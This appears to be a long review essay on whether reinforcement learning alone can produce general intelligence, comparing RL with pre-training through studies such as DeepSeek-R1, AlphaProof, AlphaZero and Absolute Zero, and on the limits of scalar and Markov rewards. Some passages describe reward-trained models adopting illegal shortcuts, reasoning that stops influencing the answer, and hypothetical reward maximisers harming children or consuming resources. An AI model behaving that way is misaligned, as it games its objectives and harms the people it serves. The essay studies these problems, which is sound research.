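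Abdulsalam and colleagues also tested the simpler method of fine-tuning the model on its own successful attempts. The model improved faster at first than it did with GRPO, then levelled off. The reward did not require every step to be legal, so a successful attempt could contain an illegal shortcut, and fine-tuning trained the model to repeat the illegal steps along with the rest. GRPO also uses failed attempts, and if an illegal shortcut appears in a larger share of the failed attempts at a problem than of the successful ones, training makes it less likely. The fine-tuned model also produced many shortcuts, but fine-tuning was less effective at separating the legal ones from the illegal ones.

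Researchers used examples to teach Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time. The model then solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within its token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts each. All of these solutions used a valid shortcut. The researchers also tested one type of shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required, and the model applied it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

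These results contradict the practical claim that RL cannot take a model beyond what its base model achieves with a realistic number of attempts. In the grammar, the model went beyond its base model by learning pieces on easier problems and assembling them on harder ones, as in the example of the two tricks. The results are still consistent with the formula for π*. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a success probability of up to about 0.3%, so the RL-trained model's solutions may have had a tiny probability from the start.

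### The few decisions that RL changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how much of a model's writing RL has to change. They tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each position. If the tokens match, the hybrid samples from the base model. If they differ, which happens at about 4% of positions, it uses the RL model's token.

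| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 61.6% |
| RL-trained model | 19.3% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 18.4% | 67.5% |

In the first two rows, RL doubles the score on one attempt but gives no advantage at 256, the same pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. Zhang and colleagues measured pass@256 in a separate, larger run. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1 and solved more problems than the RL model at 256 attempts, so a model can make the useful choices without losing variety. The hybrid's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

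One of the borrowed choices was the opening word. The RL model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its pass@1 to 13.2%, about a third of the full gain. The later choices were harder to imitate. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers made the base model write "Wait" by a fixed rule, its score fell to 4.5%. They suggest that RL may improve a model's ability to detect when its reasoning has gone wrong.

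Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that RL creates reasoning unavailable to the base model. The results also make that question look less clear-cut. The hybrid's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4% is roughly 250 choices per answer. If the base model would have made each of those choices half the time, it would make all 250 about once in 10⁷⁵ attempts. Its real chance of solving a problem is far higher, because many different texts lead to the same correct answer. Still, a model that could plausibly make each decision in a long chain can be practically unable to produce the whole chain.

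The studies therefore disagree partly because they used different tasks. Base models are trained on a great deal of competition mathematics, and they already produce many complete solutions often enough for them to appear in a few hundred samples. RL then adds little at high k, and it can lose rare solutions by concentrating on common ones. In the grammar and circuit experiments, the researchers made sure that the model started with the pieces but not the complete solutions, and RL extended what it could do. ProRL and the plain runs of Yue and colleagues still conflict over what longer training does to ordinary models.

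Sharpening is also valuable in practice, because a model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is useful only to someone who can pick out the right attempt. A proof checker makes this easy, so a developer could skip RL and sample more. When nobody can check the answers automatically, the user gets one answer, so the model's usefulness depends on pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct.

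### Human judgement and measured consequences

Both the formula and the experiments assume that the reward is already specified. Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that how capable an agent can become depends on where its reward comes from. Chatbots have mostly learned from what the paper calls human prejudgement, in which a person, or a model of people's preferences, rates an answer without seeing what happens when someone acts on it. An agent trained this way cannot find strategies that its raters undervalue. The paper recommends grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor or the tensile strength of a new material.

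Suppose a coach rates a conventional training plan 7 and an unusual one 4, but runners improve by 6 points on the conventional plan and 9 on the unusual one. A model initially recommends each plan half the time. By the formula for π* with β = 1, training on the coach's ratings leads it to recommend the conventional plan 95% of the time, and more training on the same ratings will not correct this. Training on the runners' improvement leads it to recommend the unusual plan 95% of the time.

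Silver and Sutton distinguish human judgements made after experiencing a result from those made before. They count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a grounded reward, because the person has eaten the cake, but consider an expert's opinion of the recipe prejudgement.

Prejudgement sets a higher ceiling than imitation does, because people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced. A weak chess player may overlook a checkmate in four moves but can confirm it once someone points it out. Raters limit a model only when they cannot tell that an unfamiliar answer is better, which is likely to happen more often as models improve.

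Measured rewards can be slow, since it takes months to see whether a runner's training plan works. They also cover only what someone chose to measure, so a plan rewarded for making runners faster may also injure them. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a reward that combines many measurements and changes in response to the user's feedback. People would still choose the goal, and the measurements would determine which actions serve it.

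Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) document a milder side effect in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it for correct final answers. They measured how much its written reasoning influenced its answer by cutting the reasoning short at every point and checking how much the answer's probability changed. RL generally improved accuracy, but on 19 of the 40 tasks the reasoning influenced the answer less after training. On some tasks, the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason. A correct answer received the same reward either way. Adding a separate reward for reasoning that affects the answer corrected this without reducing accuracy.

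Some verifiable rewards fall on each side of Silver and Sutton's distinction. If the checker compares a model's answer with an answer key, someone must already have solved the problem, and any mistakes in the key become part of the reward. A proof checker instead tests each step against the rules of logic, so it needs no key and can reward a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before.

### Systems that learned from both people and reward

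In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. They applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base. They used no supervised examples of reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed a simple format.

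The model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. The researchers then trained a version on a few thousand examples written in a more human, conversational style, and it scored only 59.0%. This fits their suspicion about human reasoning, although they attribute the drop to the small number of examples. After further training, the final DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8%.

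DeepSeek-R1-Zero therefore shows that a model can become good at reasoning without a supervised stage to demonstrate it. Its results do not show that it went beyond human knowledge, since every AIME problem has a published answer. The model had also already been pre-trained on text full of human reasoning. Guo and colleagues give much of the credit to the potential of the pre-trained model, and they think hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can unlock that potential.

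DeepMind's AlphaProof instead learned from the proof checker of Lean, a formal language for mathematics. According to Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, its training had three stages:

- A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
- It then learned to imitate about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
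- In the RL stage, it tried to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. Each step of a proof cost it 1 point, so shorter proofs earned more.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached a silver-medal score, though the computation took days. For the hardest problems, the system also generated millions of variants of each problem as a curriculum and trained on them with another round of RL. On two sets of test problems, this raised the share solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone.

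Hubert and colleagues also report a comparison similar to pass@k. AlphaProof uses a tree search to explore possible proofs, so a weaker network can partly compensate by searching more. After RL, the system solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulated steps of search. Versions from earlier in training could not reach that level even with vastly more search, which is hard to explain if RL only made existing solutions quicker to find. AlphaProof also trained on far more problems than the models in the pass@k studies, and it could try to disprove a statement as well as prove it, so it was more likely to learn something from each problem.

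People already know the solutions to Olympiad problems, even if AlphaProof had not seen them. In October 2026, however, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, along with a version that Lean can check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. No human text contained this proof, so a system that has learned from human data can produce results that are not in that data.

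Researchers cannot tell from the proof alone whether pre-training or reinforcement learning (RL) made it possible. They could learn more by giving the same problem to the pre-RL model, with a proof checker and a very large number of attempts. If that model also finds the proof, RL mainly saved computation. If it does not, RL contributed something that sampling at that scale could not replace. Only people with access to the pre-RL model can run this test.

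Even the full test would not show what reward can do without pre-training, because both versions would start with the same pre-training. Hubert and colleagues call pre-training an essential foundation for AlphaProof's later stages. Yue and colleagues explain that a language model would struggle without it, because there are so many possible texts that a model writing at random would almost never receive a reward.

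Abdulsalam and colleagues come closest to testing this dependence. They repeated the grammar experiment with different pre-training data and left the RL stage unchanged. When contractions were rare in the data, the model never reliably discovered the shortcuts during RL. When contractions were more common but scattered, it still did poorly, even though the same number of contractions in longer sequences had led to many more shortcuts. The model had to have seen several contractions in a row before it could learn to merge them through RL.

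## Whether the two limits establish the case for reward

AlphaStar, AlphaProof and DeepSeek-R1 all learned from people as well as from reward. They fit poorly with the 2021 argument, in which each kind of learning is considered separately and reward is what remains after prediction and imitation are rejected.

### What the elimination leaves

Even if neither prediction nor imitation is enough by itself, it does not follow that reward is. Silver and colleagues say only that prediction is not enough "in isolation", and their objections to imitation also concern a system that only imitates. The three kinds of learning can be used singly, in pairs or all together, which gives seven options. The objections eliminate prediction alone and imitation alone. Four of the remaining five options include reward, but only one uses reward alone.

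The other option is prediction and imitation with no training on reward. The objection to fixed data sets applies here, since such a system cannot experiment to fill the gaps in its data. But it can still pursue a goal that someone supplies. For example, Núñez-Molina and colleagues' planner solved nearly every puzzle once it had a goal and accurate rules from a network trained only to predict tokens. A predictor therefore needs a goal, but training on reward is only one way to provide it.

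The two limits support a weaker conclusion, that a system pursuing goals needs something that ranks outcomes. If the solutions to its problems are not in its data, it also needs a way to produce new attempts and find out which ones work. Reinforcement learning meets both needs, but so does a search through an accurate world model. "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title for the paper by Silver and colleagues, according to McGill lecture slides on it. Eliminating unsupervised and supervised learning supports the need for goals and, for most real problems, interaction. It does not show that these are enough, because a system may need other things too.

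Silver and colleagues also argue that an agent needs many abilities to collect a great deal of reward in a rich environment. This argument describes what a successful agent would be like. That trial and error would produce such an agent is their conjecture, and the failure of other methods is not evidence for it.

There is also an argument that reinforcement learning is necessary. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) suggest in a footnote to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that any system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected reward, at least implicitly. This may be true of the problem the system solves, but it doesn't establish how the system learned to solve it. If someone gives an agent the odds for both levers and a preference for warmth, it will choose the lever with the higher expected reward, even though it has never received a reward.

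### Prediction inside reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is itself partly a method of prediction. Patel asked Sutton how an agent could learn to build a company when the payoff might come only once in ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, which he helped to invent. The agent learns a value function V, which predicts the return that will follow from each situation. After every step it calculates

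δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the old situation, s′ the new one and R the reward in between. If δ is positive, things have gone better than the agent expected, and it becomes more likely to repeat the action.

Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a bishop, and then estimates it at 0.62. There is no reward until the end of the game, so with γ at 1, δ is 0.12. The program can reinforce the capture immediately, even if the game lasts another forty moves. It also uses δ to correct its earlier estimate, so later predictions are training data for earlier ones.

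Patel also wondered whether reward carries enough information for an agent to learn everything it needs. Sutton replied that an agent learns from all of its sensations, not just from reward. Silver and colleagues give much the same answer when they ask whether the reward signal is too impoverished. Everyone in this dispute accepts that the agent should learn to predict, but they disagree over whether it should start with a large stock of human text or with the results of its own actions.

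This leads to two research programmes. One adds reward to a model trained on human data, as the developers of current language models do. The other replaces human data with reward and the agent's own experience.

### The case for starting with human data

In a 2016 lecture, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, estimated how much information a machine receives from each example under each kind of learning.

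| Kind of learning | What the machine has to predict | Information per example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | A reward that arrives once in a while | A few bits, for some examples |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised | Any missing part of its input | Millions of bits |

LeCun compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top.

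For a reward that only says pass or fail, the information depends on how often the learner passes. If it passes with probability p, each attempt provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. With p at 0.5, that is 1 bit. With p at 0.0001, it is about 0.0015 bits, because the learner nearly always fails and learns almost nothing from failing again. Pre-training that raises the success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 therefore makes each attempt nearly 700 times as informative. This is the main practical reason for training on human data first.

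The number of bits in a signal doesn't measure how useful it is. Most of the millions of bits in a video describe things like the texture of the carpet, and one bit indicating whether the kitchen is clean may be more useful to a cleaning robot than all of them. LeCun's comparison also applies to any prediction, whether or not the data comes from humans. A robot that predicts what its own camera will see next receives just as many bits as one that predicts somebody else's video. Sutton can therefore accept LeCun's figures and still reject pre-training on text, because he thinks the bits should come from the agent's own experience.

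Learning from text has an advantage over learning from a camera because people have already done much of the work of discovery. A robot could watch a kitchen for years without learning why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together, but it could learn this from one sentence on a label.

### A programme of learning from experience

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton describe how agents might learn mainly from experience. They expect such agents to differ from chatbots in four ways.

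- **Streams.** A chatbot usually deals with a short conversation and carries little or nothing over to the next. An experiential agent would keep learning for years, so it could pursue goals that take months. A health assistant might follow someone's sleep and diet through a whole winter and change its advice as it went.
- **Grounded actions.** The agent would do more than exchange text with people. It might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.
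- **Measured rewards.** The agent would learn from grounded rewards, such as exam results, instead of human prejudgement.
- **Planning from experience.** The agent would learn a world model and use it to compare actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the assistant would predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep.

Silver and Sutton illustrate the risk of imitating human reasoning by imagining an agent trained on the thought of earlier periods. Five thousand years ago, it might have learned to explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and three hundred years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world. An agent that never does this will repeat the mistakes of its own time.

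This is a good reason to let an agent run experiments, but it doesn't justify withholding textbooks. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had studied it first, and knew which of its predictions to test. Silver and Sutton's leading example, AlphaProof, also began with human work. They say that it started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more, but they do not suggest that it could have done without the human proofs.

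The essay is therefore less radical than its title. Silver and Sutton predict that experience will dwarf human data, but their claim that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects again applies to imitation alone. They also note that experience can include human data. For example, a dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes people.

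Silver and colleagues make the same point in the 2021 paper, where they list teachers and libraries among the things an agent might encounter. An agent in a world with libraries could earn more reward by reading. To understand what it read, it would probably have to learn how sentences tend to continue, which is most of what a model learns in pre-training. Unlike a model in pre-training, the agent would choose its own reading and could check it against the results.

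### The bitter lesson

Sutton bases his argument for leaving out human data altogether on the history of AI. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", he observed that researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that could use more computing power eventually overtook those programs. Many people took this as support for language models, which improve as developers add computing power. Sutton told Patel that developers also put a great deal of human knowledge into these models. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the lesson.

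Patel answered that most supporters of language models already expect future computing power to go into learning from experience, but want to start from a language model. Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge does not have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and fail to switch to the method that scales.

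The record is more mixed than this. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had started from human games, but AlphaStar's developers considered human data critical, and DeepSeek-R1 was already a language model when it began learning from reward. It is also unclear whether the argument in Sutton's 2019 essay counts against pre-training. One of the successes in the essay is statistical speech recognition, which learned from large collections of recorded human speech and beat methods built on hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Pre-training resembles the statistical approach because it also applies a general method to human data.

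Sutton himself told Patel that the lesson is an observation about seventy years of history, and need not hold for the next seventy.

### Whether pre-training can be a prior

A prior is what a learner believes before it sees the evidence. Patel suggested that imitation gives language models a good prior, because it lets them get some answers right, and experience can then improve on those. Sutton disagreed, because a prior has to be an initial belief about some truth, and he said a language model's training contains no truth about what it should say. He contrasted this with reinforcement learning, where the right action is the one that brings the most reward.

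Sutton is right about a model that never receives a reward. Its training text shows what someone said, but nothing in the data makes that the right thing to say. But adding a reward supplies the missing truth. The formula for π*, the best policy when training penalises moving away from the original model, has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs. The original model's probabilities take the place of the prior, and the reward term takes the place of the evidence. The formula does not depend on where the original probabilities came from. A model trained on text is a good prior if it gives useful answers a reasonable probability, which developers can measure by sampling from it.

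Sutton also accepted that people could supply prior knowledge to a reinforcement learner, since the learner could check it against reward. This is close to what Patel proposed. The remaining disagreement is whether a network that has first learned to imitate can keep learning well afterwards. Experiments can test this however "prior" is defined.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about how people learn. Sutton said that infants wave their arms and move their eyes without anyone to copy, that psychologists do not recognise imitation as a basic animal learning process, and that squirrels do not go to school. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, which involves so many steps that no one could work them all out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed but considered such copying a small addition to trial and error and prediction, and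 said that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

The nut harvester example counts against him here. Squirrels have rewards and a lifetime of experience, but they have never built one. One reason is that a squirrel's brain is small. Another is that human engineers begin with what earlier engineers knew, so a researcher who wants a machine to build harvesters has reason to take that "small addition" seriously.

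### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero is the best evidence that a machine can learn without human examples. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2018. It was given only the rules of the game and began with random moves. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training. The finished version played Stockfish 1,000 times, winning 155 games and losing 6. The same algorithm also mastered Go and the Japanese game of shogi. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed that AlphaZero would give up pieces for a better position, even when the benefit came much later.

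The games had several features that made this possible. The rules gave AlphaZero a perfect world model, so it could look ahead without error. The result of every game was clear. AlphaZero played against a copy of itself, so it always had a reasonable chance of winning and each result was informative. It could also play very quickly, completing 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. A kitchen robot that cleaned once a day would need about 120,000 years to clean that many times.

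DeepMind later removed one of these advantages. MuZero, introduced in 2019, planned with a model it had learned itself and matched AlphaZero at all three games. But Patel, passing on a point from the philosopher Toby Ord, noted that DeepMind had to train a separate MuZero for each game. Sutton replied that nobody had tried to build one agent for all of them, and that a person's life is a single world in which chess is just one situation among many. He then conceded that researchers have no good automatic methods for making what an agent learns in one situation carry over usefully to another. He meant this as a criticism of deep learning in general, but it is a serious problem for his own programme, which needs such methods most because its agents can't get their breadth from human data.

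In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues extended self-play to reasoning. One language model both invents problems and solves them. Each problem consists of a short computer program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out whichever of the three is hidden. Running the program shows whether the answer is right, so no person has to mark it. The model also earns a reward for inventing problems of suitable difficulty. It gets nothing for a problem it always or never solves. Otherwise, the reward is the share of its attempts that fail, so a problem it solves in a quarter of attempts earns 0.75.

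The method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on code, from 40.2% to 50.4% on coding and mathematics tests. Earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems prepared by people scored slightly lower. The model improved three times as much on mathematics as on coding, although the method trained it only on programs.

The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The model had already been pre-trained on a vast amount of human text and code, without which it could not have written a valid program to practise on. Gains were also larger for bigger models of the same family, at 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. *Absolute Zero* therefore shows that reward can replace human examples after pre-training, and AlphaZero shows that it can replace them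 altogether in a game with exact rules, but neither shows that it can do so in an open-ended world.

### Ineffable Intelligence and OaK

Silver has left DeepMind to attempt this. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026), his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, was formed in November 2025, and he became a director in January 2026. Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, the largest first funding round of any European start-up. It aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In September it announced six more cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

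In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe its plan as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. They summarise the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent is to learn "in a world built to teach it". Human knowledge may still enter through the design of that world, because someone has to decide what it contains and which problems the agent faces. The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously. One test of the idea would be whether an agent that started without human data could become competent at something with no exact rules, such as conversation or laboratory work.

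Sutton's own plan is an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", which he presented in 2025. An OaK agent looks for useful features in its experience, such as being near a door, and sets itself the task of bringing each one about. It learns a policy for each task, called an option, then learns to predict where the option leads, and plans with those predictions. By repeating this cycle, the agent can build plans from larger and larger pieces. Reward sets the overall goal, but much of the learning is prediction. Sutton presented OaK as a vision rather than a finished system, because it requires neural networks that can learn continually without losing what they already know, and he did not think researchers had reliable methods for this.

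### Goals that a reward cannot express

Even with unlimited experience, an agent can pursue a goal through reward only if someone can write the goal as a reward. Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. Two of those colleagues, Precup and Singh, were also among the four who wrote "Reward is enough".

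One of their examples is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Similarly, suppose a cleaning robot has to mop the hall and then the kitchen with product A or product B. Either will do, but it must use the same one in both rooms. Let the rewards for using A and B in the hall be a₁ and b₁, and in the kitchen a₂ and b₂. Each acceptable plan must earn more than either unacceptable one, so a₁ + a₂ and b₁ + b₂ must each be greater than both a₁ + b₂ and b₁ + a₂. But the two acceptable totals add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable totals. The acceptable plans therefore cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

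The designer can fix this by adding a record of which product the robot used in the hall to the robot's situation, then giving a reward of 1 in the kitchen for a match. Silver and colleagues allow an agent's decisions to depend on its whole history, so this result does not refute them. It does mean that, before writing the reward, a designer has to know what the agent must remember.

Abel and colleagues also wrote an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. They ran it on sets of 200 random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions. Nearly every set included tasks with no suitable reward, so the problem is not confined to contrived examples. They also found tasks that a designer can express in each of several environments separately, but not with a single reward that works in all of them. This is a problem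 for a general agent, because its designer cannot know in advance where it will be used.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

- **Completeness.** For any two options, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
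- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than a coin flip between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Adding the same first step to two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a number from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

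The first four are the standard conditions for having a utility function. The fifth makes it possible to build up the utility u of a history one step at a time. If t is the first step and h is everything after it, then

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is its discount. The mopping task fails the fifth condition, because using A in the hall makes A better in the kitchen, while using B makes B better.

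Some reasonable goals fail the third. Suppose a robot should clean as well as possible while breaking no more than one glass a month on average. Plan A scores 5 for cleanliness and breaks one glass, and plan B scores 8 and breaks two. Only A is allowed, so the designer prefers it. Now suppose that each plan has a 50% chance of being cancelled, in which case the robot does nothing. On average, A scores 2.5 and breaks half a glass, while B scores 4 and breaks one. Both are now allowed, so the designer prefers B for its higher score. Adding the same chance of cancellation to both plans has reversed the designer's preference.

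A defender of reward can reply that the designer should penalise each broken glass instead of setting a limit. This restores independence but changes the goal. Any planner that maximises expected utility, not just a reinforcement learner, faces the same difficulty, because it also has to meet the first four conditions. An imitator does not have to meet them. It can copy a person who keeps to a limit without representing the limit as a number, so in this respect human examples can convey something that a reward cannot.

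### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number at all. Silver and colleagues had said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a weighted sum can never select some good compromises. For example, if three ways of cleaning score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cleanliness and quiet, then under any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme methods scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4. The weighted sum therefore never selects the compromise, even if the designer wants some of both.

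Instead of a weighted sum, the reward could be the lower of the two scores, so that the extremes earn 0 and the compromise earns 4. The agent has to keep track of both totals until the end of the evening, but the reward is still one number.

Strict priorities are harder to express as a reward. Suppose safety always comes before cleanliness, however small the risk, and cleanliness is worth at most 100 points. To stop a robot from accepting a one-in-a-million risk of injury for a perfectly clean kitchen, the penalty for an injury must exceed 100 million points. For a one-in-a-billion risk, it must exceed 100 billion. No finite penalty is large enough for every risk, so the goal fails the continuity condition. Few people have such a goal, though, since most accept a tiny risk of injury whenever they use a kitchen knife.

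Vamplew and colleagues also argue that several separate rewards would make an agent more adaptable. A robot that has learned about cleanliness and quiet separately can adjust at once when a baby arrives and quiet becomes more important, while one that has seen only a combined score has to learn again. They add that an agent with separate objectives can explain which trade-off it made. In their view, the pebble collector that Silver and colleagues present as a route to general intelligence closely resembles the machine that, in a famous warning, turns all available resources into paperclips.

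The adjustable reward that Silver and Sutton propose partly answers this. If the reward responded to signs of human concern, people could correct a paperclip maker long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton accept that this does not guarantee the agent will do what people want.

None of this supports prediction or imitation as an alternative to reward. Vamplew and colleagues object only to the form of the reward, and want agents to learn from several rewards instead of one. They agree that a single reward is enough to produce knowledge, learning and imitation.

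### Invention and prohibited experiments

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes the more sweeping claim that agents trained on reward can optimise but cannot invent. His example is protecting transmitted data against errors. The simplest method is to send everything several times, and trial and error could find the best number of repetitions. A block code instead adds a short summary to each block of data, which lets the receiver reconstruct damaged parts. Glukhov considers this a different kind of idea, and says that no agent trained to maximise a single reward could arrive at it.

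Later evidence makes this claim hard to defend. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment, a network trained on a single reward discovered shortcuts that were not in its earlier training data. Glukhov also says that an inventor imagines a future unlike any in past data and then selects it. AlphaZero's search does this in a small way when it examines positions that have never occurred in any game.

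Glukhov's objection about safety is stronger. He points out that the kitchen robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the utensils, the pets and the children. The designer has to rule this out in advance, because a robot cannot learn by trial and error that it must not kill anyone. The designer also has to prohibit more actions as the robot becomes more capable.

Silver and colleagues give part of an answer when they discuss innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so they accept that some knowledge has to come before experience. This knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from the designer in machines. But a designer cannot list everything that might go wrong in a kitchen. Human data is the most practical source of such knowledge, because people have already written at length about accidents. A robot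 pre-trained on that writing can predict what will happen if it leaves a pan of hot oil unattended. Otherwise, it would have to learn this by starting a fire, or by practising in a simulation built by people who already knew it.
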